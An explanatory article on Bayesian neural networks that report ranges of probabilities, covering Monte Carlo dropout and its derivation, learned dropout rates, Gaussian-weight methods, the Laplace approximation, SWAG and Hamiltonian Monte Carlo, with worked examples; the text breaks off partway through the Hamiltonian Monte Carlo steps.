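# Bayesian neural networks that report ranges of probabilities: Monte Carlo dropout, calibration and decisions under risk

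## What does a range of probabilities say that a single probability does not?

A neural network classifier sorts inputs into classes. For example, it might sort photographs of skin lesions into melanoma, harmless mole and other conditions. Its output for a photograph depends on its weights, often millions of numbers, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of labelled examples. Ordinary training produces one value for each weight. A Bayesian neural network instead has a probability distribution over the weights, so many settings of the weights are possible, and each can give a different probability of melanoma for the same photograph, such as 0.2 for one setting and 0.4 for another. Users can average these probabilities and also report the range they span.

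Medicine is a common motivation for reporting ranges. In the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) observes that doctors are used to blood tests that come with an interval around the measured value, and that they expect some measure of confidence from a classifier too. But an ordinary classifier already outputs a probability, and a value such as 0.3 already indicates uncertainty, so it is not obvious what a range adds.

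### How a classifier arrives at one probability

The last layer of a classifier computes a score for each class, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the scores z₁, …, zₘ into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ))

Softmax takes the exponential of each score, which makes every value positive, and divides by the total, which makes the values sum to one. Scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 become probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. Softmax guarantees only that the outputs have the form of probabilities. They sum to one even if the photograph shows something outside the three classes, such as a bicycle.

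With fixed weights, the network gives this photograph 0.66 every time, which is a point estimate. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, trace this to the way networks learn. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure, makes many small corrections to the weights and typically stops near one peak, a setting that fits the data better than its neighbours. It does not record other settings that fit about as well, some of which might have given this photograph 0.4 or 0.9.

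### Three events in ten trials, or 300 in 1,000

An example with one unknown shows what a single probability leaves out. Suppose an event has some long-run frequency ν, and an observer has seen it happen in 3 of 10 trials. Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a distribution over the plausible values of ν before any data arrive. A uniform prior treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. The observer then calculates the likelihood, which is the probability of the data for each ν and is proportional here to ν³(1 − ν)⁷. Multiplying the likelihood by the prior and rescaling the product so that it integrates to 1 gives the posterior, the distribution over ν given the data.

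For s events in N trials and a uniform prior, the posterior is a Beta distribution, for which Grefsrud and colleagues give the mean and the variance:

mean = (s + 1) / (N + 2)

variance = mean × (1 − mean) / (N + 3)

A 95% range leaves out the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the posterior.

| Data | Mean | Standard deviation | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 events in 10 trials | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.11 to 0.61 |
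| 300 events in 1,000 trials | 0.30 | 0.014 | 0.27 to 0.33 |

The two means are so close that anyone who heard only "about 0.3" could not tell the cases apart, but new evidence would change the means by very different amounts. If ten more trials bring eight events, the mean rises from 0.33 to 0.55 in the small sample but only from 0.300 to 0.305 in the large one. The width of the range indicates how far the probability could still move.

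The prior also affects the result. The small sample has a mean of 0.33, compared with a raw frequency of 0.30, because the uniform prior pulls the estimate towards one half. Grefsrud and colleagues compare this with Haldane's prior, which puts all its weight on the values 0 and 1 and reproduces the raw frequency exactly. After a single trial in which the event occurs, Haldane's prior yields a probability of 1 with zero variance, that is, complete certainty, whereas the uniform prior yields 2/3. Yet of the two, only Haldane's prior gives estimates that are right on average over repeated samples. The choice of prior hardly matters with 1,000 trials, but it matters with ten and almost entirely determines the result with one, so a range computed from scarce data partly reflects the prior.

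### Model uncertainty and data uncertainty

Even an observer who knew ν exactly could not predict the next trial. Researchers call this leftover randomness data uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty. Doubt about ν itself is model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, and more data could reduce it. In the counting example the two add up. Score the next trial as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not; the variance of that score is then

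mean × (1 − mean) = average of ν(1 − ν) + variance of ν

where the average of ν(1 − ν) measures data uncertainty and the variance of ν measures model uncertainty. After ten trials the numbers are 0.2222 = 0.2051 + 0.0171. After 1,000 trials they are 0.21016 = 0.20995 + 0.00021. A hundredfold increase in data cut model uncertainty by a factor of about eighty and left data uncertainty roughly where it was. It is also worth noticing how small the model's share is: 8% of the total, even after only ten trials. Most of the doubt about one single trial is plain chance.

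Valdenegro-Toro lists noisy sensors, random processes and disagreement among the people who label the examples as sources of data uncertainty in real classifiers. Repeatedly measuring a table with a ruler, for example, gives slightly different numbers, and taking more measurements does not make the ruler less noisy. The standard example of model uncertainty is a network trained on 100 dogs and one cat. It gets many cats wrong, and adding more photographs of cats to the training set fixes this. Model uncertainty also comes from small training sets and from gaps in the data, where no training example resembles the new input.

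The boundary between data uncertainty and model uncertainty is less fixed than their definitions suggest. More training examples cannot remove data uncertainty, but a different kind of input sometimes can, as when a biopsy settles a case that a photograph leaves open. Valdenegro-Toro reasonably counts a wrongly specified model as a source of model uncertainty, but a posterior over the weights of one network covers only the functions that network can express. If none of them is right, more data will narrow the range around a wrong answer. Likewise, if ν drifts over the years in the counting example, 1,000 old trials produce a tight range around a frequency that no longer applies.

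A single probability does not show why a model is uncertain. A melanoma probability of 0.5 for a skin lesion may mean that half of similar lesions were malignant across thousands of training examples, or that the training set contained nothing similar. More examples would help in the second case but hardly at all in the first.

### The predictive integral

In a Bayesian neural network the weights, written together as w, take the place of ν. The training data D turn a prior over weights into a posterior by Bayes' rule:

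p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The prior p(w) is often a plain bell curve around zero for every weight. The likelihood p(D | w) is high for settings under which the network gives high probability to the correct training labels, and p(D) is the constant that makes the posterior sum to one. For a new input x, the probability of a class y is an average over all possible weights:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

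This is the predictive integral. The factor p(y | x, w) is the softmax output under one setting of the weights, and the posterior determines how much that setting counts. We can estimate the integral by drawing settings at random from the posterior, running the input through the network once for each, and taking the simple mean of the outputs. A simple mean is enough because more plausible settings are already drawn more often. We call each run a pass, and the mean over passes the average probability.

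The average probability generally differs from the point estimate, even when the point estimate comes from the centre of the posterior. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, three equally plausible settings of the weights give one class a score of 1, 3 and 5 relative to the other, which correspond to probabilities of 0.73, 0.95 and 0.99. The middle setting alone gives 0.95, but the average is 0.89, because lowering the score from 3 to 1 changes the probability more than raising it from 3 to 5. MacKay, in *The evidence framework applied to classification networks*, called this pull away from the extremes "moderation" and argued that a classifier's output should be averaged over the posterior, which performed better than using the most probable weights. A single averaged probability therefore keeps part of the benefit of having a distribution over weights.

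Averaging the probabilities hides their spread. A lesion's average probability of being melanoma is 0.30 if every plausible setting of the network's weights gives 0.30, but also if half of them give 0.05 and half give 0.55. A probability range, an interval taken from the values over the passes, distinguishes the two cases because it is wider in the second.

### Other intervals that go by the same name

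The standard error of the average probability is easy to mistake for the range of probabilities. It measures only the error that comes from averaging a finite number of passes. Suppose the passes for one lesion have a standard deviation of 0.13, as the posterior does after three events in ten trials. The mean of 100 independent passes then has a standard error of 0.13/√100, or 0.013, and the mean of 10,000 has a standard error of 0.0013. In both cases, the passes themselves run from about 0.11 to 0.61. More passes shrink the standard error, but only more training data can be expected to narrow the range. A researcher who reported the standard error of 100 passes as the network's uncertainty would understate that uncertainty tenfold.

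Some methods, of which conformal prediction is the best known, output a set of possible labels, such as "melanoma or harmless mole", built so that the correct label is in the set for, say, 95% of patients. Such a set contains possible outcomes, whereas a probability range contains possible values for the probability of one outcome. The two are easy to confuse because in regression, where a network predicts a quantity such as blood pressure, people commonly ask for an interval that contains the outcome itself. Valdenegro-Toro defines a 95% interval this way. Checking whether a probability range contains the outcome makes no sense for a yes-or-no event, because the outcome is either 1 (melanoma) or 0 (not melanoma), and neither number lies between 0.11 and 0.61.

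A probability range should contain the true probability. Coverage is the share of ranges that do, and for 95% ranges it should be about 95%. In the counting example, the uniform prior achieves exactly this coverage if the frequencies that occur in practice are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An approximate posterior for a neural network has no such guarantee. Coverage is also hard to check, because a photograph usually occurs once and has one label, so we can't observe its long-run frequency.

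A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 30% of all lesions given a probability of 0.30 should turn out to be melanomas. A single case cannot show whether this holds, and Grefsrud and colleagues point out that nobody can verify by experiment that a classifier's outputs equal the long-run frequencies. Researchers therefore group many cases with similar probabilities and compare each group's average probability with the fraction that turned out to be melanomas. This comparison ignores the spread of probabilities for each case, so a classifier can have well-calibrated averages and badly chosen ranges.

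Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. For example, a clinic may buy a new camera, or its patients may have skin tones that were rare in the training set. Calibration and coverage measured before such a change may not hold after it. In principle, ranges should be most useful here. Model uncertainty is low where training examples are dense and should grow where they are sparse, so unfamiliar photographs should get wide ranges.

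### Early work, and why exact answers are out of reach

Researchers had most of these ideas by the early 1990s. In *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*, Denker and LeCun (1990) complained that the outputs of typical classification networks did not satisfy the axioms of probability. They gave a way to compute the mean and variance of the outputs "consistent with the input and the training data". In *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, MacKay (1992) put error bars on a network's weights and outputs. In his doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, Neal (1994) made predictions by integrating over the posterior, but noted that there was no obvious way to translate prior knowledge into a distribution over weights and that the integration was computationally very demanding.

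The second obstacle is that the constant p(D) is itself an integral over every possible setting of the weights, which becomes harder to compute as networks grow. A grid with ten values per weight has 1,000 points for three weights and 10¹⁰⁰ points for a hundred, which is already too many to evaluate, and a modern image classifier has millions of weights. The predictive integral has no closed formula either.

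Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids computing the normalizing constant because it needs only the product p(D | w) p(w). It moves through the space of weights so that, in the long run, it visits each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran an especially accurate version, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, on networks for small photographs and film reviews, using 512 of Google's TPU chips. A single draw from the posterior can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. They offered the method as a reference for judging methods that need less computation, and did not suggest deploying it.

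Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Position* that the field has become too pessimistic about sampling. They say newer samplers that start from a trained network, a kind they develop themselves, add only about as much time as the training took. Large language models have billions of weights, whereas current applications of these samplers, they concede, typically involve only millions, though they expect larger ones to follow.

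Most practitioners replace the posterior with an approximation that takes less computation, such as Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of one trained network in each pass. The range of probabilities then describes the approximation rather than the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues compared several such methods with their near-exact posterior samples and found that the predictive distributions differed, even for methods that predicted well.

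## How does Monte Carlo dropout get a range from one trained network?

Monte Carlo dropout builds on dropout, a training technique that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced in 2012 to reduce overfitting, in which a network matches its training examples closely but does worse on new ones. Gal's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016), describes dropout as an ad hoc technique whose inventors motivated it with a metaphor about sexual reproduction instead of a theory. Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani argued that dropout training amounts to approximate Bayesian inference. If so, users can get a range of probabilities by leaving dropout on after training.

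### Masks in training and in prediction

The hidden layers of a network, which lie between input and output, consist of units that each compute one number from the numbers in the layer before. Dropout's main setting is the dropout rate p, the probability of dropping a unit. For each training example, the software draws a mask, a random list of zeros and ones with one entry per unit, and multiplies the units' outputs by it. A unit whose entry is 0 contributes nothing to that example's prediction. The software then adjusts the weights as usual and draws new masks for the next step. Because any unit may be missing, training favours weights that still work when units are dropped.

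Dropping units would shrink the totals that reach the next layer, so most software multiplies the surviving outputs by 1/(1 − p), where p is the dropout rate. This keeps each unit's average contribution the same. For example, with a dropout rate of 0.5, the software doubles the surviving outputs.

At prediction time, standard practice is to turn the masks off and use every unit, which yields a point estimate. Monte Carlo dropout keeps the masks random:

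1. Draw a fresh mask for every layer that uses dropout.
2. Run the input through the masked network and store the softmax probabilities, one for each class.
3. Repeat until there are T passes, and so T lists of probabilities.
4. Average the T values for each class to get its average probability, and build its range from their spread.

Monte Carlo dropout does not change training, so it works on any network already trained with dropout. Running T passes multiplies the computation per prediction by T. Gal notes that users can avoid much of the delay by filling a batch with T copies of the same input, which the hardware processes in parallel, each with its own masks. Grefsrud and colleagues used 200 passes and found that using 50 or 500 made no significant difference.

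Software often has a single switch between training and prediction mode, so using training mode to keep dropout on can also change how other layers behave. Batch normalisation, for example, rescales a layer's outputs using the examples in the current batch during training, but uses stored averages during prediction. Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, put the whole network in prediction mode except for its dropout layers, so that the dropout masks were the only source of randomness.

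### Eight masks, worked out by hand

Suppose a network separates melanomas from harmless moles, and its last hidden layer has three units. For one photograph, the units contribute 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5 to the melanoma score minus the mole score. With two classes, softmax reduces to the sigmoid function, which turns this difference s into a probability of melanoma, 1/(1 + exp(−s)). The ordinary network adds the three contributions to get a difference of 1.0 and a probability of 0.73.

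With dropout at a rate of 0.5, the contributions of these three units double to 2, 1 and −1 when the units are kept. There are eight equally likely masks.

| Contributions kept (before doubling) | Score | Probability of melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 |
| −0.5 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 and 0.5 | 3 | 0.95 |
| 1.0 and −0.5 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
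| all three | 2 | 0.88 |

The probabilities run from 0.27 to 0.95, with a mean of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.22. The doubling keeps the mean score at 1.0, but the mean probability is below the ordinary network's 0.73. MacKay called this pull away from the extremes "moderation". A layer of 1,000 units has about 10³⁰¹ possible masks, too many to list, so in practice T random passes approximate the full table.

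If the rate is 0.1 instead, all three units survive in 73% of passes. The mean rises to 0.72 and the standard deviation falls to 0.09, although the photograph and the weights are the same as before. When dropout acts only on the last hidden layer, as here, the variance of the score over the masks is

variance of score = p/(1 − p) × (sum of the squared contributions)

so it depends on the dropout rate and the sizes of the contributions, and on nothing else. At 0.5 the variance is 1.5, and at 0.1 it is 0.17. The spread can only measure model uncertainty if training sets the contributions, and the user or the software sets the rate, in a way that reflects how much the data leave open. Whether this happens is not obvious from the algorithm. It needs an argument.

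### The derivation

In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2016) worked with deep Gaussian processes, which are layered probability distributions over functions. They first replaced the processes' covariance functions with finite sums that have one term per hidden unit. Gal's thesis gives a simpler version, starting directly from a Bayesian neural network. In both derivations, dropout training fits a distribution over weights to the posterior.

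Training learns a weight matrix, M, for each layer. Dropping a unit has the same effect as setting all its outgoing weights to zero, so each pass uses a random version of M, in which a unit's outgoing weights are all zero with probability p and equal their values in M with probability 1 − p. Together, the layers' random matrices define a distribution over the network's weights, q(w). Each choice of M gives a different distribution, and these distributions form a family.

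Rewriting masks as random weights is exact, but looking for the posterior only within this family is an approximation. With a bell-curve prior, the posterior spreads continuously over the weights, and any weight may depend on any other. Under q, a unit's outgoing weights have just two possible settings, and units drop out independently.

**The variational objective.** Variational inference looks for the member of a family that is closest to the posterior. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, under q, of log q(w) − log p(w | D). This seems to require the intractable constant p(D), but the logarithm turns it into a separate term that does not depend on M, so it has no effect on which M is best. What remains to minimise is

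L(M) = −∫ q(w) log p(D | w) dw + KL(q(w) ‖ p(w))

The likelihood term is small when the random networks fit the training data, and the KL term is small when q is close to the prior. This step is also exact, but the closest distribution in a restrictive family may still be far from the posterior.

The likelihood term is a sum over the training examples, and each example contributes an average over all possible masks. Dropout training estimates that average using one random mask per example. If the lesion in the photograph is a melanoma, for example, the loss −log(probability of melanoma) averages 0.45 over the eight masks, but a single mask can give anything from 0.05 to 1.31. The one-mask estimate is noisy but correct on average. With suitable step sizes, the noise averages out over many updates, and training converges to the same optima as it would with the full average. Training on small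 random batches estimates the sum over examples in the same way.

**From the KL term to weight decay.** Suppose the prior for each weight is a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation 1/l. The number l is the length-scale, and a larger l favours smaller weights and smoother functions. The part of the KL term that depends on M is then approximately

(1 − p) × l²/2 × ‖M‖²

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The factor 1 − p is there because the weights take their values from M only when the unit survives.

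A distribution that sits entirely on isolated points is infinitely far, in KL divergence, from a continuous prior. In their appendix, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) therefore replace each point with a very narrow bell curve. Each unit's weights then follow a mixture of two bell curves, one at zero and one at the learned values M, for which the KL divergence has no closed formula. With many hidden units the two curves hardly overlap, so Gal and Ghahramani treat them separately and add the results. A leftover term still goes to infinity as the curves' width σ shrinks to zero. They answer that this term does not involve M, and that even at the limit of a computer's precision, with σ around 10⁻³³, log σ is only about −76. Gal also shows that the match is exact if the prior allows only a finite set of weight values.

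**Matching the two objectives.** Practitioners commonly add a penalty λ‖M‖² to the average training loss. This is weight decay, and λ sets its strength. Dividing L(M) by the number of training examples N also gives an average loss plus a multiple of ‖M‖². For classification the two agree when

λ = (1 − p) l² / (2N)

For regression the denominator also contains τ, the precision, which is one divided by the variance of the noise in the outcome. (Gal and Ghahramani's paper writes p for the probability of keeping a unit, so its formula has p where this one has 1 − p. In software that multiplies survivors by 1/(1 − p), the factor 1 − p moves to the denominator.)

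Under this formula, choosing a dropout rate and a weight decay also sets a prior. With 50,000 examples, a rate of 0.5 and λ = 0.0001, l² is 20, so each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.22. If the training set grows to 500,000 examples and λ stays the same, the standard deviation drops to 0.07. A prior should not tighten because more data came in. Keeping it fixed requires λ to fall in proportion to N, which tuning λ for accuracy alone does not guarantee.

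The derivation supports the claim that the weights learned with dropout are an approximate optimum within the dropout family, for some prior, and that the masks draw from the resulting distribution q. This is narrower than Gal's conclusion that a network already trained with dropout "is a Bayesian NN". The derivation doesn't limit how far q can be from the posterior. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) reports that the spread of the dropout predictions stayed roughly constant away from the data, where a Gaussian process's uncertainty grew.

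### What Gal and Ghahramani tested

The best-known demonstration in the 2016 paper uses a rotated digit. Gal and Ghahramani trained LeNet, a small image classifier, on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with a dropout rate of 0.5 before the last layer. They then rotated an image of a 1 in steps to make 12 images and ran 100 passes on each. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7.

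For the upright 1, the scores for the digit 1 were well separated from those for other digits in every pass. In the middle of the sequence, the scores for different digits overlapped, and the probability of a single digit could range from 0 to 1. A single pass could still give the top class for those images a probability near 1. The spread across passes can therefore reveal an odd input that one softmax output would not. But this example covers only one digit and one network, and the paper doesn't report how often wide ranges coincided with errors.

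Another demonstration used about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii and had networks extrapolate beyond the period they had trained on. None captured the seasonal cycle. Far from the data, ordinary dropout gave a confident but plainly wrong value. Monte Carlo dropout was also wrong, but it put a wide band around its value. The band kept growing with distance when the units used the ReLU function, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. With the tanh function, which levels off, the band stayed bounded. The choice of function, which people usually make for other reasons, therefore partly determines how uncertain the network appears on unfamiliar inputs.

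Gal and Ghahramani compared dropout on ten regression datasets with an earlier form of variational inference (VI) by Alex Graves and with probabilistic backpropagation (PBP), a method by José Miguel Hernández-Lobato and Ryan Adams. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) measures the accuracy of the average prediction, and lower is better. The log-likelihood (LL) is the logarithm of the predicted probability density at the true value, and higher is better.

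| Dataset | Examples | RMSE: VI | RMSE: PBP | RMSE: dropout | LL: VI | LL: PBP | LL: dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Housing | 506 | 4.32 | 3.01 | 2.97 | −2.90 | −2.57 | −2.46 |
| Concrete Strength | 1,030 | 7.19 | 5.67 | 5.23 | −3.39 | −3.16 | −3.04 |
| Protein Structure | 45,730 | 4.84 | 4.73 | 4.36 | −2.99 | −2.97 | −2.89 |
| Yacht Hydrodynamics | 308 | 6.89 | 1.02 | 1.11 | −3.43 | −1.63 | −1.55 |

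Dropout had the best log-likelihood on all ten datasets. Its error was lowest on seven, tied with PBP's on two after rounding, and higher than PBP's on the yacht data. Some margins are small. On Boston Housing, the errors of dropout and PBP differ by 0.04, with standard errors of nearly 0.2. The log-likelihood gap on that dataset is 0.11, which means that dropout gave the true house price in a typical example about 12% more probability density than PBP did.

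It is less clear how much the random masks contributed to this result. The networks had only 50 hidden units and very low dropout rates, 0.05 or 0.005. Without dropout, the same set-up still reached an error of 3.07 and a log-likelihood of −2.59 on Boston Housing, close to PBP. The variance of a regression prediction is the variance over the passes plus the noise variance 1/τ, and an automatic search had tuned τ to maximise the log-likelihood on held-out data. The log-likelihood therefore tests the two sources of uncertainty together. It does not show whether a range for a class probability contains the true probability, which the paper did not check.

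In a reinforcement learning test, a simulated agent moved around a two-dimensional world and collected rewards. The usual strategy mostly took the action with the highest estimated value and sometimes a random one. Gal and Ghahramani instead had the agent run a single dropout pass before each move and take the action with the highest estimated value in that pass, so it still tried actions with uncertain values. Its average reward passed 1 within 25 batches of training, compared with 175 for the usual strategy. The dropout agent seemed to stop improving after about 1,000 batches, which they attributed to its continued random moves.

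### Choosing the rate and the layers

A user of Monte Carlo dropout has to choose how often to drop units and in which layers. According to *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026), a study of brain tumour classification, too low a dropout rate may understate uncertainty, and too high a rate can make the predictions worse. The study capped the rate at 0.6.

The dropout rate is usually chosen by grid search, which trains a network at each candidate rate and compares the results. For a classifier of astronomical spectra, *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) searched over dropout rate and weight decay together. Accuracy peaked at rates between 8% and 18%, and the final choice was 12.5%. But accuracy mostly depends on whether the right class gets the highest probability, and several rates can be equally accurate while producing ranges of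 different widths. Gal recommends choosing the rate by log-likelihood on held-out data, which, unlike accuracy, is sensitive to overconfidence.

*Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation for ACORN, a geometric deep learning tracking pipeline* (2025), a particle physics study, trained one network at a dropout rate of 10% and then made predictions at rates from 5% to 95%. It found that the spread kept the same order of magnitude below 30%, and concluded that the rate does not matter. This test is weak because the spread can change a lot within an order of magnitude. By the variance formula for a single layer, going from 5% to 30% with fixed weights nearly triples the standard deviation of the score, and a range three times as wide could easily change a decision. Changing the rate only at prediction time also departs from the derivation, because training fitted the weights for a different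 q.

The derivation assumes dropout before every layer of weights. Gal and Ghahramani interpret dropout in only some layers as a mixture, with a distribution over the weights in those layers and point estimates elsewhere. Their LeNet experiment used dropout in only some layers. Image classifiers often have dropout only near the output, because dropout after the earlier layers tended to reduce accuracy when people made predictions with the masks off. Gal and Ghahramani report much better results for some networks when the masks stay on. With dropout in every layer, each layer may also need its own rate, and *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) observes that there are no firm rules for finding the best values. A grid search quickly becomes impractical because four candidate rates in each of ten layers make more than a million combinations.

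### Learning the rate

Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, proposed learning the rates during training, together with the weights. Minimising the ordinary training loss would not do, because random masks make the data harder to fit and the rates would tend to shrink towards zero, taking the ranges with them. The variational objective supplies the missing counterweight. For one layer, the full KL term is approximately

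(1 − p) × l²/2 × ‖M‖² − K × H(p)

where K is the number of units that feed the layer and H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy of the mask, which is largest at p = 0.5. With a fixed rate, the entropy term is a constant, and the original derivation could ignore it. Once the rate can vary, the term pushes it towards 0.5, and the data push it back down. Since training divides the whole KL term by N, the push towards 0.5 weakens as examples accumulate. It is stronger in wide layers, where K is large.

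Training by gradients also needs to know how the loss would respond to a small change in p, and a mask entry that is either 0 or 1 gives no smooth response. Gal and colleagues replace it with a draw from the Concrete distribution, a continuous stand-in for a discrete variable:

z = sigmoid( [log p − log(1 − p) + log u − log(1 − u)] / t )

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, and t is a temperature, typically 0.1. The software multiplies the unit's output by 1 − z. If p = 0.1 and u is 0.5, z is practically 0 and the output barely changes. If u is 0.95, z is 0.999 and the output falls to nearly 0. z takes a value in between only when u is close to 0.9. A unit therefore drops out in about 10% of draws, as before, but z now varies smoothly with p.

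On artificial data from a straight line with noise, the learned dropout rates fell as the amount of data grew, as the theory predicts, from near 0.5 in every layer with ten data points to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. On MNIST, accuracy was 98.6%, the same as with hand-tuned dropout. The rates in the first layers went to zero given enough data, while those in later layers stayed positive and rose with the size of the network.

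On CamVid, a set of road scenes in which the network labels every pixel, the gains in accuracy were slight. Intersection over union, the overlap between predicted and true regions as a share of their combined area, was 65.8% without dropout, 67.2% with Monte Carlo dropout at a hand-tuned rate of 0.2, and 67.4% with learned rates. Calibration also improved, and starting rates from 0.05 to 0.5 led to similar final values. The regression results were mixed. Four methods were ranked by log-likelihood on nine datasets, with 1 as the best rank. Learned rates had an average rank of 3.56, compared with 2.56 for hand-tuned dropout, and caught up, at 2.44, only after a further adjustment of the noise level. The main benefit of learning the rates is that one training run replaces a search that could take weeks for a large image model.

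Concrete Dropout remains in use. Chavare's crash model has 25 dropout layers, all of which started at a rate of 0.10. After training, the rates ranged from 0.078 to 0.143 and were highest in the layers that bring in the shape of the car part. The entropy term had a fixed weight of 0.001, and a larger weight would have pushed all 25 rates closer to 0.5, so the method still had a value to set by hand, although Chavare calls it "hyperparameter-free". Caterino, Demianski and colleagues (2026) used Concrete Dropout to estimate astronomical distances in *Model-independent calibration of gamma-ray bursts with Bayesian neural networks*. They point out that the user still has to set the temperature, the length-scale and the precision, though in their case precisions from 5 to 34 gave nearly identical results.

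## Which other methods give a range, and do they work for large language models?

Monte Carlo dropout learns one set of weights. Its predictions vary between passes because each pass applies a different random mask, and someone usually has to choose the dropout rate. Some other methods learn how much each weight may vary, or measure this after training. Others train several networks and compare their predictions. Most of these methods predate large language models, and several need too much computation to apply to an entire large language model.

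### Learned Gaussian weights

The most direct alternative gives every weight its own bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, with a mean m and a standard deviation σ. In 2015 Charles Blundell and colleagues proposed Bayes by Backprop, which trains both numbers. At each step the software draws a random number ε from a standard bell curve for every weight and sets

w = m + σε

The loss now varies smoothly with m and σ, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust both. The objective is the variational one from the derivation of dropout. Its likelihood term shrinks σ for weights where a small change would make the predictions much worse, and its KL term keeps σ large for weights that have little effect on them. At prediction time, each pass uses a new random draw of all the weights.

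Training now has to find twice as many numbers, and the random draws make the gradients noisier. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) write in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* that the popular versions struggle even on moderately sized problems. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, their Bayes by Backprop network got 91.1% right, compared with 91.9% for both an ordinary network and Monte Carlo dropout.

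Their own method, IVON, replaces Adam, the usual training algorithm. It also learns a bell curve per weight, but it computes σ from the curvature h, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weight moves away from m:

σ = 1/√(N(h + δ))

Here N is the number of training examples and δ is the weight decay. IVON estimates h from a gradient that training already computes. If the gradient at m is g and the curvature is c, then the gradient at the random point m + σε is about g + cσε. Multiplying this by ε/σ gives gε/σ + cε². Over many draws, ε averages zero and ε² averages one, so the result averages c.

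If h + δ is 0.02, then σ is 0.032 with 50,000 examples and 0.010 with 500,000. The bell curves narrow as data accumulate, whereas a fixed dropout rate does not adjust to the amount of data. But when Shen and colleagues fine-tune on small datasets, they do not tie N to the number of examples, so the width again depends on a setting.

Shen and colleagues used IVON to train a 773-million-weight GPT-2 from scratch on about 49 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training took about as long as with AdamW, a standard variant of Adam. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better, was 12.6 with IVON and 13.0 with AdamW. Averaging over several draws of the weights lowered it further, but only with more than eight draws. IVON therefore avoids most of the extra training time that Gaussian weights usually need, but averaging over draws still takes repeated passes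 through the model. IVON also works poorly with batch normalisation, which many image classifiers use.

### Fitting a bell curve after training

The Laplace approximation starts from a network already trained in the ordinary way. Near its peak, the logarithm of the posterior looks like a parabola, so the method approximates the posterior with a bell curve, whose logarithm is a parabola. The trained weights give the centre of the bell curve, and the curvature of the log posterior at its peak gives the width. With a single unknown, the variance is one divided by the curvature.

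In the counting example, the Laplace approximation is accurate for a large sample but poor for a small one. After three events in ten trials, the log posterior is 3 log ν + 7 log(1 − ν) plus a constant. It peaks at 0.30, where its curvature is 3/0.3² + 7/0.7², or 47.6. The approximation's standard deviation is therefore 1/√47.6, or 0.145, and its 95% range is 0.02 to 0.58, while the exact range is 0.11 to 0.61. They differ because the posterior is lopsided. After 300 events in 1,000 trials, both ranges are 0.27 to 0.33. In a neural network, the posterior can also have several peaks, and a bell curve around one of them misses the others.

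With many weights, the curvature becomes a matrix with a row and a column for every weight, so seven billion weights would give 49 billion billion entries. The simplest solution is to treat only the last layer as uncertain. Another is KFAC, which ignores links between layers and approximates each layer's part of the matrix as a product of two smaller matrices. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other does the same for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights and a trillion curvature entries, but its two KFAC factors have a million entries each.

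A user could now draw weights from the bell curve and run passes as before, but in practice a linear version tends to predict better. It assumes that the class scores change in proportion to small changes in the weights, which turns the bell curve over weights into a bell curve over scores. One ordinary pass gives the centre of this curve, and the gradient of each score with respect to the weights is used to calculate its width. The software then draws random scores from the curve and applies softmax to each draw. Thousands of draws take almost no time, because each involves a handful of scores instead of the whole network. The slow step is computing the gradients for every new input. For the last layer alone, the gradients are that layer's inputs, which the pass has already produced.

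SWAG, which Maddox and colleagues introduced in 2019, measures the width differently. It continues training with a large, constant step size, so the weights keep moving around the peak, and records them at intervals. It then fits a bell curve to the recorded weights, including some of the correlations between them, and draws new weights from it for each pass. How far the weights move depends on the step size as well as the data, so the user's choice of step size affects the width of the range.

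### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

The posterior of a neural network need not be shaped like any of these bell curves. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo makes no assumption about the shape. It treats the weights as the position of a ball on a landscape whose height is

U(w) = −log[p(D | w) p(w)]

so that plausible weights lie in the valleys. One draw proceeds as follows:

1. Give each weight a random momentum r, drawn from a standard bell curve.
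2. Move the ball without friction in many small steps. In each step, w changes in proportion to r, and r changes in proportion to the downhill slope of U.
3. Compute the total energy H = U(w) + ½‖r‖² at the start and at the end. Keep the new weights with probability min(1, exp(H_start − H_end)), and otherwise stay at the old ones.

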